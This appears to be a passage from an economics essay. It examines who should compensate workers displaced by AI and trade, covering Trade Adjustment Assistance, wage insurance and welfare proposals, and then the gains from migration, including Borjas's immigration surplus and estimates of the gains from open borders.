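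Beraja and Zorzi (2023) argue for slowing automation even if the government does not care about equality. A firm can wait years for a machine to pay off, while displaced workers need money most in the first years after losing their jobs. Firms therefore automate too fast, and slowing them down raises total consumption early on, when those workers value it most. If this is right, a temporary tax on automation would correct a mistake in how firms invest as well as share the gains.

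### Who would pay for the losses from AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask who would have to pay whom if AI replaced many workers. In their model, people have to build the AI, whereas most models treat a new machine as equipment that firms buy. The need for people to build the AI divides workers into three groups.

Substitutable workers, such as customer-service staff and translators, do tasks that AI can also do. Firms will not pay them more than AI would cost for the same work, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can either build AI or work elsewhere. Their wages rise faster than total income because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Everyone else, including nurses, teachers and many managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and their wages rise in line with total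 income.

Jackson and Kanik leave the third group out when they study taxes, because it needs no help and gains only its usual share. The table follows their simplest illustration, scaled to a starting wage of $50,000. The two remaining groups, substitutable and complementary workers, are equally large. Only the complementary workers, here called builders, can build AI. Firms start using AI when one builder can produce enough of it to replace one substitutable worker.

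| Workers replaced by one builder's AI | Substitutable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Tax on builders to keep losers whole | Tax on builders to share gains equally | Builders' gain per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2.25 | $33,333 | $75,000 | 22% | 28% | $1.50 |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% | $2.00 |
| 9 | $16,667 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% | $3.00 |
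| 16 | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% | $4.00 |

The tax rate needed to keep substitutable workers at $50,000 first rises and then falls, because builders' income eventually grows much faster than the workers' losses. As one builder's AI goes from replacing one worker to four, each substitutable worker loses $25,000 and each builder gains $50,000. From four to 16, each substitutable worker loses another $12,500 and each builder gains another $100,000. But a government that wants both groups to benefit equally has to keep raising the rate, because the gap between their wages keeps growing.

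In this illustration, substitutable workers' wages fall as long as AI improves. If these workers can also help to build AI, their wages stop falling once AI has taken over all their old tasks, and then rise with total income. Retraining some of them as builders raises their pay but does not narrow the gap for the rest. More builders make AI cheaper, so the wages of both groups fall together.

Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so moving a dollar costs exactly a dollar. The last column shows that soon after firms start to use AI, builders gain barely more than a dollar for each dollar that substitutable workers lose, so even a small loss in the transfer would make full compensation impossible. At Hendren's cost of $1.50 to $2 per dollar moved, full compensation would become possible only when one builder's AI could replace between 2.25 and 4 workers.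 This is a rough guide, since wages would also change if people worked less, but it suggests that the losers from AI will be hardest to compensate at the beginning, before the gains have grown.

### If one company makes the AI

Many proposals would tax AI companies instead of the people who work for them. Dario Amodei, whom Jackson and Kanik quote, has said that sharing the gains will involve taxes on people like himself, "and maybe specifically on the AI companies". In the competitive version of Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on AI companies would raise nothing because they make no profit.

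A monopoly makes a profit by charging more for AI, so other firms adopt it more slowly. Substitutable workers' wages fall less and builders' wages rise less, but total output is lower and the monopolist keeps part of that output.

At first, the monopolist's profit is smaller than the substitutable workers' losses, so even taking all of it would not fully compensate them. In Jackson and Kanik's illustration, the profit covers the losses only once one builder's AI can replace about 5.9 workers. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders. A tax on builders alone would be enough at every stage, again assuming it does not change how much they work. Jackson and Kanik add that the same reasoning applies to other scarce things AI needs, such as computing equipment, energy and land, whose owners also gain.

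The government could instead cap the price of AI at the competitive level. Output would rise, and with the right transfers every group of workers would be better off than under the monopoly. Taxing all of the monopolist's profit has the same effect in the model, but only because Jackson and Kanik assume that a company that keeps no profit, however much it produces, would choose the competitive level of output. A real company might stop investing. They leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profits speeds up the development of AI. If it does, a price cap would give workers a larger share of today's gains but could delay later ones.

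## Compensation schemes that have been tried or proposed

In 1962, as the United States prepared to lower its tariffs, President John F. Kennedy argued that workers hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help them, and the programme lasted sixty years. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) explains how it worked and why it did not reach most of the workers Congress meant to help.

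### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Those who did could receive up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they took free training. But for more than six years nobody received anything, because the tariff commission rejected all 26 applications that workers filed. It approved the first in November 1969.

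Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. In the system that developed, a group of at least three workers, their union or their employer sent a petition to the Department of Labor. An investigator then looked at the company's sales and its customers' purchases to see whether imports had contributed to the layoffs. From 1993, workers could also qualify if their plant moved to Mexico or Canada. If the investigator approved the petition, the workers laid off from that workplace, who could number in the hundreds, could each apply to their state for income support, training and help with moving costs.

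| Period | What changed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1969 | Strict test of cause | Nobody until November 1969 |
| 1975–1981 | Looser test, larger payments | 1.3 million workers |
| 1981–1982 | Congress cut payments and the Reagan administration judged claims more harshly | Officials approved fewer than 15% of claims, down from 81% in 1980 |
| 2004–2006 | Workers who made parts for affected products now qualified | About 130,000 workers a year |
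| 2010 | Service workers now qualified, and people in training could receive payments for up to two and a half years | About 280,000 workers |
| Since 2022 | Congress let the programme lapse | No new workers |

The programme now serves only workers whose petitions officials had already approved, and the second Trump administration has proposed ending it altogether.

The programme was small compared with the harm, even while it was running. Leibenluft cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that the China shock eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 390,000 workers, roughly a fifth of that number, and some of them had lost their jobs to imports from countries other than China. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training.

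### Whether retraining helped

In the best-known official evaluation, the research firm Mathematica reported in 2012 that participants had nearly caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but had spent so long out of work while training that they were worse off overall, even counting their benefits. It estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Mathematica acknowledged that four years might be too short to see the full benefit of training, that the Great Recession fell within the period, and that people who joined the programme might have differed from those who did not.

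The economist Benjamin Hyman found a way around this last problem. Some investigators at the Department of Labor approved far more petitions than others, even within the same industry. If two groups of workers lost their jobs in similar circumstances, one could get help because its petition happened to reach a lenient investigator. If the group that got help later earns more than the other, the programme is the likely reason. Hyman followed displaced workers through 20 years of census data.

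Leibenluft reports that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while studying but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better jobs. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, an extra $50,000 would make up perhaps half of the average loss that Davis and von Wachter found. The earnings advantage faded over time only in states with short training courses.

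Hyman's result is the more convincing of the two because it covers a longer period and compares people who differ mainly by luck. But it applies most directly to workers whose petitions could have gone either way. Any investigator would have approved a group with an overwhelming case, and its members may have benefited differently from training. An earlier study by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci also suggests that the benefit came from training rather than from the programme as a whole. Recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not, although people who choose to train may be easier to employ anyway.

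### Wage insurance

The 2009 version of the programme also offered wage insurance to workers over 50. For two years, it paid half the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year, reaching the $10,000 limit after two years. That total is about 12 percent of the average long-term loss for someone who had earned $50,000.

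Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with those just too young. Leibenluft reports that the payments, though small, raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent during the two years after a layoff, but had no effect on employment after that. Total earnings over four years rose by $18,000, and the government recovered more money than it spent.

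Wage insurance starts paying when someone takes a new job, which is when unemployment benefits stop. This makes a disappointing first offer easier to accept, so the worker begins paying tax sooner. Income-based transfers usually lead recipients to work less, but wage insurance seems to have led them to work more, so at this scale it cost the people who gained from automation and trade nothing.

More generous wage insurance would probably not pay for itself. If the government covered the entire gap between a worker's old and new wages until retirement, the worker would have no financial reason to look for better pay, and employers could offer less, knowing the government would make up the difference. The evidence on wage insurance comes from people around 50, and people of 30 may respond differently.

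### The European fund

The European Union has run a similar scheme, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, since 2007. Under rules adopted in 2021, a national government can apply when at least 200 workers lose their jobs in a major restructuring, usually within four months at a single company and its suppliers or within six months across an industry in one region. The fund covers 60 to 85 percent of the cost of retraining, job-search help and grants to start a business, and the national government pays the rest. The fund does not replace unemployment benefits or make up for lower wages.

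The government no longer has to show that trade caused the layoffs, which is the hardest part of an American petition, because layoffs caused by automation or the move away from fossil fuels also count. But the requirement for 200 layoffs still excludes many people. If one call centre replaces 200 staff with AI, they can get help, but 200 people laid off by 40 small accounting firms in different regions usually cannot. In 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the fund to workers whose employers are about to lay them off, which would help people earlier but would not solve this problem.

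### Why payment falls short

Hyman's study was possible only because officials disagreed so much about why people had lost their jobs, which also meant that workers' support depended partly on which investigator read their petition. The cause of a layoff will be even harder to establish for AI. Imports are recorded at the border, but a firm can adopt AI, lose a customer and correct earlier over-hiring in the same year. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) notes that some observers suspect firms of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. If benefits depended on what employers reported, a firm could exaggerate the role of AI to help its former staff, or deny it if admitting it would raise the firm's taxes.

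Delay and uncertainty also keep people away from these schemes. Applications to Trade Adjustment Assistance fell sharply after the cuts of 1981, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed. A later scheme for towns that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement had a total budget of less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out, by which time much of the harm had been done.

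Politics explains why Congress did not fix these problems for good. Congress created or expanded the programme alongside trade legislation in 1962, 1974, 1993 and 2002, when supporters of trade needed votes. In 2002, for instance, Democrats demanded a larger programme in return for extending the president's authority to negotiate trade deals. Once such a law had passed, its supporters had already got what they wanted, and the displaced workers had little left to bargain with. By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance" and putting their effort into stopping imports. (The expansion of 2009 is an exception, since it was part of a law to fight the recession.)

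Compensating workers who lose from trade seems to reduce opposition to it. In a study of the 2004 election that Leibenluft describes, Yotam Margalit found that the president's party lost more votes over job losses when foreign competition caused them, and more still where officials had rejected a larger share of workers' applications for help. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with a record of successful petitions for help asked for less tariff protection. So politicians who expect to need votes for another trade deal have a reason to deliver the compensation they promise.

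The winners have less reason to compensate displaced workers when the cause is automation, because a company can replace its bookkeepers with software without a vote in Congress. A trade agreement needs such a vote, which gives the losers' representatives a chance to demand compensation.

Workers could still threaten unrest, but *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would make the winners share the gains out of self-interest. In its model, automation raises capital owners' share of income, which makes a revolt more likely. A government that acts for the owners can slow automation, share the gains or suppress the workers. It prefers suppression, which leaves more room to automate, unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. As capital accumulates, the owners in a democracy also become more willing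 to support a coup. The model does not predict how any particular democracy will behave, and a government that needs workers' votes faces different incentives.

### A safety net that asks no cause

President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out Trade Adjustment Assistance and pay better unemployment benefits to everyone. The columnist Matt Bruenig (2026) makes a broader version of this argument about AI in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. Capitalist economies pay people for working or for owning things, so anyone without a job or much wealth needs another source of income, whether they are a child, are too ill to work or have lost a job to a machine. Americans already go from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig therefore thinks the usual tools of a welfare state will work: generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, and child care, education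 and health care that do not depend on having a job.

Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will keep most of the gains, because customers can switch easily between hundreds of competing models, some of which are free to run on a powerful enough computer. If he is right, the companies will make modest profits, and a special tax on them will not raise much. The money for compensation would have to come from taxes on the people who gain from cheap AI, as in the competitive version of Jackson and Kanik's model.

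A general system avoids disputes over why someone lost their job, and it is harder to abolish because many more people rely on it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate, so a "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" could easily protect the wrong people. Leibenluft also sees something perverse in giving a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

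However, a welfare state does not fully compensate the losers. A worker who loses a $50,000 job and quickly finds one that pays $40,000 is safe from poverty but loses $10,000 a year. Unemployment benefits stop when the new job starts, and health care and child allowances don't make up the difference because the family already had them before the layoff. Bruenig's 60 million job losses include many that do little lasting harm, so benefits that suit the typical case will fall well short for a person who has spent 20 years with one employer.

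This matters less to someone who thinks that governments owe people security rather than their old income. On that view, the worker on $40,000 has no better claim than a neighbour who has always earned $40,000. But then the defence of automation depends on society looking after everyone reasonably well, rather than on the winners being able to fully compensate the losers. Leibenluft tries to satisfy both views with a high minimum for everyone and a supplement for people who suffer unusual harm. Officials would still have to decide who qualifies for the supplement, though a mistake would cost the worker less.

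The present American system is very different from Bruenig's. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Florida pays unemployed workers at most $275 a week for at most 12 weeks, a total of $3,300. That is less than 4 percent of the average long-term loss for someone who earned $50,000. Public opinion may also be an obstacle. In polling that Bruenig cites, 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to unemployment from AI by creating well-paid jobs, while 17 percent preferred direct income support.

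### Proposals for AI

The possibility of mass displacement has prompted many proposals in 2026. In July, more than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now". According to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026), the statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It calls for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing workers but proposes no specific laws, so the signatories can agree that governments should prepare while disagreeing about who should pay whom.

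Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out how to insure workers against disruption from AI and what it would cost. In earlier work, summarised by Brookings (2016), Litan argued for wage insurance on the grounds that most people learn a new job best by doing it. If workers can afford to accept lower pay at first, employers have a reason to hire and train them, whereas a government course may not lead to a job. Brookings also noted the main weakness of wage insurance, which is that people who move between low-paid jobs have little pay to lose and so receive little.

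Goldman Sachs Research has estimated that AI could eventually displace about 11 million American workers. If each had earned $50,000 and received the old programme's $10,000 maximum, wage insurance would cost roughly $110 billion, before counting any extra tax revenue. If each lost the average amount in Davis and von Wachter's data, their losses would total roughly $935 billion. A government could probably afford the insurance, but it would leave almost nine-tenths of the losses uncovered.

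Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how fast AI will displace people does not justify delay. This is a reasonable lesson from the earlier programme, which took seven years to help anyone. In the same organisation's study of that history, Leibenluft recommends funding that matches the scale of the disruption, quick payment without complicated approvals, and freedom for workers to choose their next step. He wants training and income support provided together, since few people can study for a new occupation without money to live on.

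Solon and Gramm reply in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Mathematica's evaluation partly supports this, since participants lost a lot of working time while they trained. But wage insurance got people back to work sooner, and the trainees Hyman studied eventually earned more. The record is therefore stronger evidence against slow programmes and short courses than against all help.

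Other proposals aim to prevent losses as well as pay for them. Brookings sorts the options into four groups.

| Strategy | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs | An Illinois law that bars community colleges from using AI in place of teachers |
| Steers | Lead firms and workers towards less vulnerable jobs | Tax rules that stop favouring software over staff; recruiting more nurses |
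| Buffers | Reduce the harm to people who lose work | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, retraining |
| Shifts | Change how people share in wealth and work | Public wealth funds, a shorter working week |

Only the buffers and some of the shifts compensate anyone. Like Lehr and Restrepo's temporary tax, the brakes give workers time to adjust, but a ban raises no money and can block even very productive uses of AI. Brookings warns that retraining does not by itself create good jobs, and that the United States spends little on it by international standards and gets poor results.

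### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, had questioned the focus on technology before the economists issued their statement. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame weak wage growth on policies that strengthened employers, such as allowing unions to decline and the minimum wage to lose value. They argue that the best way to protect workers from AI is to improve their bargaining position.

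Stronger unions could secure workers a share of the gains before anyone loses a job, which would leave the government less to redistribute afterwards. They could also negotiate over which tasks a firm automates, as Hollywood screenwriters did when they won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023. But higher wages make replacing workers more profitable, so a union that wins higher pay without control over automation could speed up its members' displacement. Unions are also weakest where they would be most useful, since Brookings reports that fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to one and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

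Bargaining power cannot replace the income of someone already out of work, so the institute's later *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would combine bargaining power with a safety net by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give workers a reason to join. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* describes a version that would replace 60 percent of the old wage for at least six months, with an extra layer for AI displacement funded by taxes on AI platforms. Someone who earned $50,000 would receive $15,000 over six months, compared with $3,300 in Florida. Unions would have a direct interest in defending this arrangement, so it might also last longer than Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

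### Who would reach people who were never hired

Most of these schemes would not help graduates who can't find jobs when firms stop hiring beginners. According to Brookings, 55 percent of business leaders and 68 percent of investors expect less entry-level hiring.

| Scheme | What a person needs in order to be paid | Would it reach a graduate who was never hired? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | A layoff that officials link to trade | No |
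| Unemployment insurance | A lost job and enough past work | Usually not |
| Wage insurance | A new job that pays less than the old one | No |
| Child allowances, public health care | To be a parent, or to need treatment | Yes, for those needs |
| A universal cash payment | Nothing | Yes |

*Resilient by Design* proposes two programmes to address this gap. AI Adjustment Insurance would give displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount from a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. An "AI Dividend", proposed by a politician in Semafor, would start automatically when economic indicators reached certain levels. The money would come from a tax on AI use and from government shares in the leading AI companies.

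A universal payment reaches the graduate because it goes to everyone, whatever they have lost, but this also makes it a very expensive way to compensate anyone in full. In a country where 1,000 of the 100,000 workers have each lost $10,000 a year, dividing the winners' entire $15 million equally among all the workers would give each of them $150. Giving every loser $10,000 this way would cost $1 billion a year, 100 times the total loss. A universal payment makes more sense if AI displaces a large part of the workforce, because much more of the money then goes to people who have lost something.

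Graduates who miss out on a first job also lose the experience it would have given them, which a dividend cannot provide. Brookings suggests apprenticeships and a large effort to recruit people into nursing and the building trades, which have been short of staff for years. These would be open to people with no work history, but the United States subsidises apprenticeships far less than university degrees.

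## Who gains from migration, and by how much

In most models, trade raises total income, but the evidence that automation does so is weaker. To judge whether migration raises total income, economists have to decide whether to include the migrants' own income. They have usually counted only the gains to natives.

### The immigration surplus

In *The Economic Benefits from Immigration*, Borjas (1995) worked out how natives can gain even though migrants compete with them for jobs. He calls natives' net gain the immigration surplus. His basic model assumes that migrants and natives do the same work equally well and that everyone has a job. It also assumes that natives own all the capital, such as buildings and equipment, and that its amount is fixed.

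Suppose a country has 100,000 workers, of whom 10,000 are migrants, and everyone earns $50,000 a year. Without the migrants, the wage would be $51,500, because employers would compete for fewer workers. Employers fill the most valuable jobs first, so the first migrant adds almost $51,500 to the country's output and the last adds about $50,000. All of them earn $50,000, so the average migrant adds $750 more than employers pay. The surplus from all 10,000 migrants is $7.5 million.

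Employers also save $1,500 on each of the 90,000 native workers, or $135 million in total. This is a transfer from native workers to owners of capital and adds nothing to natives' total income.

Borjas expresses the surplus as a share of GDP:

surplus = ½ × *s* × *e* × *m*²

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to wages, *e* is the percentage by which wages fall when the workforce grows by 1 percent, and *m* is the migrants' share of the workforce. Migrants lower wages by *e* × *m*, and the average migrant produces half that amount more than they are paid. Because migrants are a share *m* of all workers, employers gain ½ × *e* × *m*² of the total wage bill from migrants' work, or ½ × *s* × *e* × *m*² of GDP. Native workers lose *s* × *e* × *m* × (1 − *m*) of GDP.

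Borjas used values of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for the United States, which then had a GDP of $7 trillion. The invented country has the same values.

| | Invented country | Share of GDP | United States, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native workers | −$135 million | −1.9% | −$133 billion |
| Owners of capital | +$142.5 million | +2.0% | +$140 billion |
| Natives together | +$7.5 million | +0.1% | +$7 billion |

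The surplus was worth less than $30 a year per native-born American. It grows with the square of the migrants' share, which had reached almost 17 percent by 2015. Borjas later estimated a surplus of about $50 billion a year and a redistribution of about half a trillion dollars, according to Powell (2018), who criticises him for understating the benefits of immigration.

In the factory example, the winners gained $1.50 for every dollar the workers lost. Here owners gain only about $1.06, so natives as a group come out behind if a worker's dollar counts even 6 percent more than an owner's. Full compensation is also out of reach if taxing owners costs them more than $1.06 for each dollar that workers receive, and Hendren's estimates for moving money from rich to poor were $1.50 to $2. (Some workers own shares through their pensions, so they get back part of what they lose.)

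The surplus also exists only because wages fall. If migrants had no effect on wages, they would receive everything they added to output, and natives would gain nothing from this source. Someone who argues that immigration leaves wages unchanged cannot also claim Borjas's surplus. If wages fell by 1 percent for every 1 percent more workers, the American surplus would have been about $25 billion, but native workers would have lost more than three times as much as in the table.

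### When capital and skills change

These figures assume that nobody builds more offices or buys more equipment when migrants arrive. If investors add capital until each worker has as much as before, the wage in the example returns to $51,500. Native workers then lose nothing, and owners earn the same return as they did before migration, so the surplus disappears too. The same happens if migrants bring enough capital with them. So the large transfer and the small surplus are both mainly short-run effects.

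Natives can still gain after capital has adjusted if migrants have different skills from theirs. A country full of engineers gains from the arrival of builders, because engineers and builders make each other more productive. If migrants have the same mix of skills as natives, the country just gets bigger and nobody's wage changes. In a version of the model without capital, natives gain most when migrants' skills differ most from their own, so a highly skilled country would gain most from admitting unskilled workers.

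Capital complicates this advice, because skilled workers seem to make more use of it. In one of Borjas's simulations, half of natives are skilled and migrants make up a tenth of the workforce. The surplus is $14 billion if all the migrants are unskilled and $47.3 billion if all are skilled. If three-quarters of natives are skilled, the figures are $22.4 billion and $28 billion. Borjas warns that the wage responses behind these numbers are very uncertain, so they are better evidence that migrants' skills affect the surplus than of the size of that effect.

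Migrants can also affect natives' productivity directly. Borjas calculates that if a larger economy spreads knowledge more widely, natives could gain another $21 billion to $49 billion. He doubts this happens in a country as large as the United States and thinks crowding is more likely.

In Rasmusen's argument about crowding, a factory owner earns more when extra workers make the machines more productive, but nobody earns more when extra people use the roads, courts and other public capital that natives have already paid for. Each person gets less use out of this public capital, and part of its benefit goes to migrants through their wages. In the invented country, natives' total income is about $6.6 billion. A loss from crowding of little more than 0.1 percent of that income would wipe out the surplus, while an equally small gain from shared knowledge would double the surplus. The model therefore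 cannot show whether natives as a group gain or lose, only that the effect on their total income is probably small.

### The same work done by machines

Borjas's calculation for migrants can be extended to machines, though he did not make that comparison himself. If machines did the work of the 10,000 migrants, the wage would still fall from $51,500 to $50,000, so native workers would still lose $135 million and owners of existing capital would still gain $142.5 million. But the $500 million a year that the migrants would have earned, or 7 percent of GDP, would go to the machines' owners.

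The owners have to pay for the machines out of this money. If a machine that does one worker's job costs $35,000 a year, they keep $150 million. If they are natives, natives together gain $157.5 million, which is 21 times as much as they gain from migrants. At $49,000 per machine they gain only $17.5 million, but that is still more than twice the gain from migrants. (Nobody in this model earns a rent, so a profitable machine cannot lower total income as it could in the earlier example.)

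If a foreign company owns the machines and charges $50,000 a year for each, the $500 million goes abroad and natives gain $7.5 million, the same as from migrants. A country that rents its AI from abroad could be in this position, and it might collect less tax than it would from migrants, who live and work there. If competition between suppliers lowered the price, natives would keep the savings.

### What the migrants gain

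The place premium is the rise in earnings that a worker gets by moving to a richer country. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett estimated it in *The Place Premium* from the wages of more than two million people in 43 countries. They compared workers in the United States with workers abroad who were born and educated in the same country and had the same sex, years of schooling and work experience. A Nigerian man, for example, earns about eight times as much in the United States as he would in Nigeria (Clemens 2008).

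People who emigrate may be more able or ambitious than those who stay, so simply comparing the two groups' wages could exaggerate the gain from moving. Clemens and colleagues used five methods to correct for this and concluded that the exaggeration is usually modest. Visa lotteries provide a cleaner test because chance decides who wins. A study of Tongans who entered a lottery to move to New Zealand found that winners gained only somewhat less than the simple wage gap suggests.

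*The New Economic Case for Migration Restrictions* (Clemens and Pritchett, 2016) estimates that workers from 42 developing countries gain an average of about $15,000 a year by migrating, after adjusting for prices. Similar workers who stay home earn about $5,000 a year. McDonald's employees do nearly the same job everywhere, but their real wages differ about tenfold between rich and poor countries. This suggests that much of a worker's productivity depends on where they work.

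If migrants to the invented country could earn $12,500 a year at home, a quarter of their new wage, each gains $37,500 a year by moving. Together, the 10,000 migrants gain $375 million a year, 50 times the gain to natives.

### Estimates for the whole world

In 1984, Bob Hamilton and John Whalley made the first estimate of how much world output would rise if people could work anywhere. *Economics and Emigration* (Clemens 2011) compares their estimate with later ones and with those for trade and investment.

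| Barriers removed | Estimated gain, as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|
| Barriers to trade in goods (seven estimates) | 0.3% to 4.1% |
| Barriers to capital flows (two estimates) | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| Barriers to migration: Iregui (2005) | 67% |
| Barriers to migration: Moses and Letnes (2004) | 96.5% |
| Barriers to migration: Klein and Ventura (2007) | 122% |
| Barriers to migration: Hamilton and Whalley (1984) | 147.3% |

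Migration offers larger gains than trade because wages differ between countries far more than prices do. The costs of trading goods between countries are equivalent to a tariff of about 74 percent, while wages for similar workers can differ by more than 1,000 percent.

Clemens checks these estimates with simple arithmetic. He assumes that a billion people earn $30,000 a year and six billion earn $5,000. A migrant who gains 60 percent of the difference earns $15,000 more a year. Later migrants gain less because wages converge, so he uses an average gain of $7,500. If three billion people move, they gain about $23 trillion a year, or 38 percent of world GDP.

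The largest estimates depend on strong assumptions. The estimates shown here from Hamilton and Whalley and from Moses and Letnes assume that migrants become as productive as natives. When Moses and Letnes assumed that migrants from poor countries would be only a fifth as productive, their estimate fell from 96.5 percent to about 10 percent. Clemens considers that assumption far too pessimistic, given what migrants earn. All four estimates also assume that at least half the population of poor countries moves.

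*Immigration and Globalization* (Borjas 2015) builds a similar model of such a movement. In it, world GDP rises by $40 trillion, or almost 60 percent, but this requires 5.6 billion people to move. Wages fall by 39 percent in rich countries and rise by 143 percent in poor countries, and the income of capital owners rises by 57 percent.

Wages in rich countries fall so far in Borjas's simulation partly because he holds capital fixed. Kennan (2013), in *Open Borders*, also finds enormous gains, roughly equivalent to more than doubling incomes in poor countries. In a passage that the campaign site Open Borders (2013) quotes, he writes that wages in rich countries would fall relatively little and recover as investment caught up. This is plausible if migration is gradual. But in Borjas's simulation the rich countries' workforce grows more than fivefold, and supplying that many people with equipment,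 housing and roads would probably take decades.

Many people might also prefer to stay at home. When Borjas assumes that moving costs each worker ten years of their original pay, the gain falls from $40 trillion to $28 trillion. He points out that construction workers in Puerto Rico could earn $20,000 a year more on the American mainland, yet two-thirds of Puerto Ricans have not moved. Docquier, Machado and Sekkat put the gain from open borders at only 18 percent of world GDP. They relied on a Gallup survey that asked people whether they wished to emigrate, and in their main case 1 percent of Indians ever leave.

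Clemens and Pritchett reply that people answer such surveys with today's dangerous and illegal routes in mind. They also compare places with and without visa barriers. People from Guadeloupe can move freely to mainland France, where real wages are 60 percent higher. Haitians need a visa for the United States, where real wages are 600 to 800 percent higher. If attachment to home explained most of the wage gap, Haitians would have to be far more attached to home than Guadeloupeans are.

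Estimates for smaller movements are easier to believe because they don't depend on predicting how billions of people would behave. In the two such studies that Clemens reports, between 0.8 and 2 percent of people in poor countries move, and world GDP rises by 0.6 to 2.3 percent. That is roughly 1 percent of world GDP for each 1 percent of poor countries' people who move. Even this much migration could produce gains similar to those from removing every remaining barrier to trade in goods.

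### Whether migrants could weaken what makes rich countries rich

If much of a worker's productivity comes from the country where they work, the gains from migration depend on that country staying productive. The economist Paul Collier argues that poor countries are poor largely because of their institutions and social norms, and that migrants bring some of these with them. Small numbers of migrants adapt, but a large and fast inflow might change the receiving country before they adapt.

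Borjas adds this possibility to his simulation. If migration lowers rich countries' underlying productivity halfway to the level of poor countries, the world gains $8.8 trillion instead of $40 trillion, and the original residents of rich countries lose $2.3 trillion. If it falls three-quarters of the way, the world loses $5.5 trillion. Borjas offers these figures as an illustration and has no evidence on which case is realistic. He also assumes the full drop happens as soon as borders open, however many people move, so the simulation cannot show how much migration would be safe.

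Clemens and Pritchett try to find the safe amount. In their model, each additional migrant raises world output by moving to a more productive place but may lower productivity there. The best rate of migration depends on three things:

- Transmission (τ) is the share of the productivity gap between the two countries that migrants bring with them.
- Assimilation (*a*) is the share of migrants' remaining disadvantage that disappears each year.
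- Congestion (*c*) is how much worse the harm gets as migrants who have not yet assimilated become a larger part of the population.

The rate that maximises world output, as a share of the receiving country's workforce each year, is approximately

*m*\* = (*a* − ρτ*g*) / (ατ*g* + *c*)

where ρ is the rate at which people discount future income (5 percent), α is labour's share of income (0.6) and *g* is a measure of the initial productivity gap (about 0.89).

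Clemens and Pritchett estimate transmission and assimilation from American census data on migrants from nine countries. For example, five years after arriving, Bangladeshis earn 45.6 percent less than natives of the same age, sex and education. Productivity in Bangladesh is about 92 percent below the American level, so the migrants seem to bring half of the gap with them, and they lose about 5 percent of their disadvantage each year. To estimate congestion, Clemens and Pritchett compare average earnings in 1,185 American areas. Earnings rise slightly with the share of immigrants until it reaches 30 percent, then fall, and are about 10 percent lower where immigrants make up 70 percent of the population. They conclude that *c* is no higher than 0.5.

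With these values, the formula gives about 4 percent a year for Bangladeshis and about 1.4 percent for Somalis, the lowest of the nine groups. The United States and Britain admit about 0.3 percent of their population a year from poorer countries. Clemens and Pritchett conclude that the argument about institutions could justify some limits on migration, but not limits as strict as today's. They add that their model leaves out benefits such as new investment and the faster assimilation of migrants' children.

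The result supports a gradual increase in migration more convincingly than it shows how large the increase should be. For Guyana the formula gives about 20 percent a year, far beyond what the census data can test. A migrant's own pay is also weak evidence of how their votes or habits affect other people's productivity. Comparing local areas would miss harm to national politics, and it could miss local harm too, because migrants tend to settle where pay is already high. Still, Clemens and Pritchett found no sign of slower productivity growth in rich countries with more migrants from poor ones. About half of Toronto's people were born abroad and its economy has not collapsed, but there is no comparable evidence about the arrival of billions of migrants.

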